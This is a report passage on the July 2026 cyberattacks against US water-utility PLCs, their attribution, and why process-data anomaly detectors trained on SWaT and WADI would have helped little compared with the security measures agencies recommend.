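The study's hardware test is more convincing. The model ran on a PLC built around a Raspberry Pi with 4 GB of memory, and the whole program used about 709 MB. This is evidence that a small neural network can run on an industrial controller of that kind, although many older PLCs have far less memory. The study used logged data, without connecting the model to a running plant.

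### The attacks of July 2026

In late July 2026, attackers disrupted water systems across the United States. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on 30 July, states that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. Operators could no longer monitor or, in some cases, control some of their equipment. The reported effects included flooding and loss of pressure.

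Loss of pressure can affect water quality as well as supply. Pressure normally keeps outside water from entering the pipes, and when it falls, untreated groundwater can seep in. An alert from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Utilities often issue boil-water notices as a precaution, before tests show whether the water is contaminated. According to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe.

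Minnesota was among the states affected, with attacks on at least 30 municipal water facilities. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that public works staff in the town of Braham found the problem when they noticed that the well supplying the water tower was malfunctioning, and then isolated the affected system.

According to the FBI notice, the severity of the damage depended on the equipment involved, whether the affected PLC only monitored a process or also controlled it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. At least one utility also found unexpected changes to its control programs at several sites.

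In August, CISA gave the first national count, saying it had observed malicious activity against "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector during July, as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) refers to utilities instead of systems, but one utility can have several exposed systems, so the number of utilities may be lower. The count covers all of July and includes every targeted system, whether or not attackers disrupted it. CISA confirmed reports from at least 12 states.

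SecureWorld also reports CISA's view that none of the attacks caused significant disruption. This is hard to reconcile with the flooding, boil-water notices and manual operation that the agencies had described in July. CISA may have meant that no community lost its water service for long, but the attacks did disrupt the utilities that had to run their equipment by hand.

### Who was responsible

Neither the FBI and EPA notice nor the CISA alert of 30 July names an attacker. The FBI advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) blames a group linked to Iran for a campaign under way since at least March. The FBI and its partner agencies last updated that advisory on 22 July, five days before the first incidents in the notice, so it cannot be evidence of who carried out the later attacks.

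Press reports have mostly been careful about attributing the attacks to Iran. *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 31 July that an industry memo mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence linking the country to the Minnesota incident. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported on 20 August that Iran-linked groups were suspected. A week later, *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) noted that officials had not formally attributed the attacks.

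On 30 November, Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) described a sustained campaign by CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies connect to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, against water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the group had moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls. Geller's *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (2026) attributes earlier attacks on US water utilities to the same group and links to coverage of the July campaign. That is a stronger statement than officials had made by late August.

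### Why a process-data detector would have helped little

The detectors tested on SWaT and WADI compare readings with a model's estimates. If an attack stops the readings, the detectors have nothing to compare. GDN, for example, predicts each 10-second step from the previous five, so its whole input is missing 50 seconds after the last reading. A timer that raises an alarm after a minute without data would report the loss more reliably and would need no training.

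Even when readings continue, a detector can warn only after the process or its data have changed. Fung and colleagues' GRU, for example, took more than 100 seconds to detect SWaT's attack on AIT504. An operator who can still control the plant may be able to use such a warning, but one who has lost control must still send someone to the site and wait for them to arrive.

An alarm does not close an exposed connection. If staff restore a controller without securing the connection, attackers can disrupt the controller again. Attackers who understand a learned detector can also weaken it.

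How much a detector could contribute depends on the effect of the attack. The first three effects in this table come from the July notices and the last two from the advisory on the earlier campaign:

| Effect | What the detector receives | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Operators lose monitoring | No readings, or old ones repeated | Little beyond a timer |
| Operators lose control, but readings continue | Normal readings until the process changes | A warning once the process departs from normal |
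| Pressure loss or flooding | Unusual pressures, flows or levels, if the sensors still report | Possibly an earlier warning than a fixed limit gives |
| Alarm and shutdown functions stop working | Normal readings until the process changes | An alarm that does not depend on the PLC |
| Operators' screens show false data | True or false readings, depending on the source | A warning if readings contradict one another |

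None of the benchmark scores measures these contributions, because the recorded attacks did not cut off the historian or disable the plant's alarms.

### What a detector could still add

The fourth row of the table is the best case for a detector. In the campaign that the FBI and its partners attribute to Iranian-affiliated actors, changes to the PLCs' control programs disabled critical alarm and shutdown functions, so equipment could enter unsafe conditions without any warning to the operators. At one site, the altered program kept the process running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits.

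A detector on a separate computer would not depend on those alarms. If it still received correct readings, it could detect a tank filling past the level at which the inlet valve normally closes. It could also find changes too gradual for a fixed limit to catch early, as GeCo did on SWaT.

A detector that takes its data from the same source as a falsified display receives the same false values. Those values may still contradict other readings, for example when a tank's level seems steady while more water flows in than out. A second sensor with its own connection would provide a better check.

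Leaks, worn pumps and stuck valves can break the same relationships between readings that attacks do. A detector could therefore help a utility that is never attacked, although the attack labels in SWaT and WADI cannot be used to measure how much. The utility would also need staff to handle false alarms, which may be difficult for a small system.

### What agencies recommend first

In its July alert, CISA asked utilities to disconnect PLCs from the public internet, protect them with new passwords, and allow remote access only from known devices. It also advised them to keep a clean backup of each PLC's program. Utilities that need remote access should route it through a gateway or a virtual private network instead of connecting directly to the PLC. CISA addressed this advice to utilities of every size. Even those with mature security programmes may not know about a modem that a contractor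 installed.

In their notice, the FBI and EPA also recommend measures that limit the damage if an attack succeeds. Staff should practise running the plant by hand and test their backups and standby equipment. They should also compare the programs running on their PLCs with known good copies, and keep the PLCs' key switches in the position that blocks changes. Comparing the programs can reveal an altered one before it affects the water, which a detector that uses only process readings cannot do.

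These priorities date back to at least February 2024, when CISA (2024) summarised a fact sheet it had produced with the EPA and the FBI. The fact sheet lists eight actions for water systems, starting with reducing exposure to the internet. The others are assessing security, changing default passwords, keeping an inventory of equipment, preparing response plans, making backups, fixing vulnerabilities and training staff. Anomaly detection is not on the list, and the July 2026 notice still refers utilities to the fact sheet.

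Other advice does include monitoring. In a release about threats to one manufacturer's PLCs, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) tells owners to install security updates, isolate PLCs from the internet where possible, control access, and then monitor their control systems for "anomalous or malicious activity". Such monitoring could include a detector trained on process data, but it could equally mean watching network traffic or changes to PLC programs, so the NSA is not endorsing the models tested on SWaT and WADI.

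Cost is another reason to secure connections before adding a learned detector. The EPA notes that security improvements often involve changes in procedure instead of expensive hardware or software, so systems with limited technical resources can make them. A learned detector needs months of clean data, someone to maintain the model and someone to respond to its alarms. For a small utility with an exposed PLC, securing the connection is cheaper and addresses the weakness common to the July attacks.

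For utilities that do want to use AI, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, including PLCs. The guidance's four principles are to understand the risks of AI, assess whether a particular plant has good reason to use it, set up governance that includes continuous testing, and build in human oversight and safeguards.

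A detector that only raises alarms fits the last principle fairly well, since a person still decides what to do. Continuous testing is harder because, although a utility can measure false alarms during normal operation, it would need fresh attacks to find out whether the detector still catches them after a change of season or a new pump. iTrust can stage attacks on SWaT, but a utility would have to stage them on equipment that supplies its customers or settle for a simulation.
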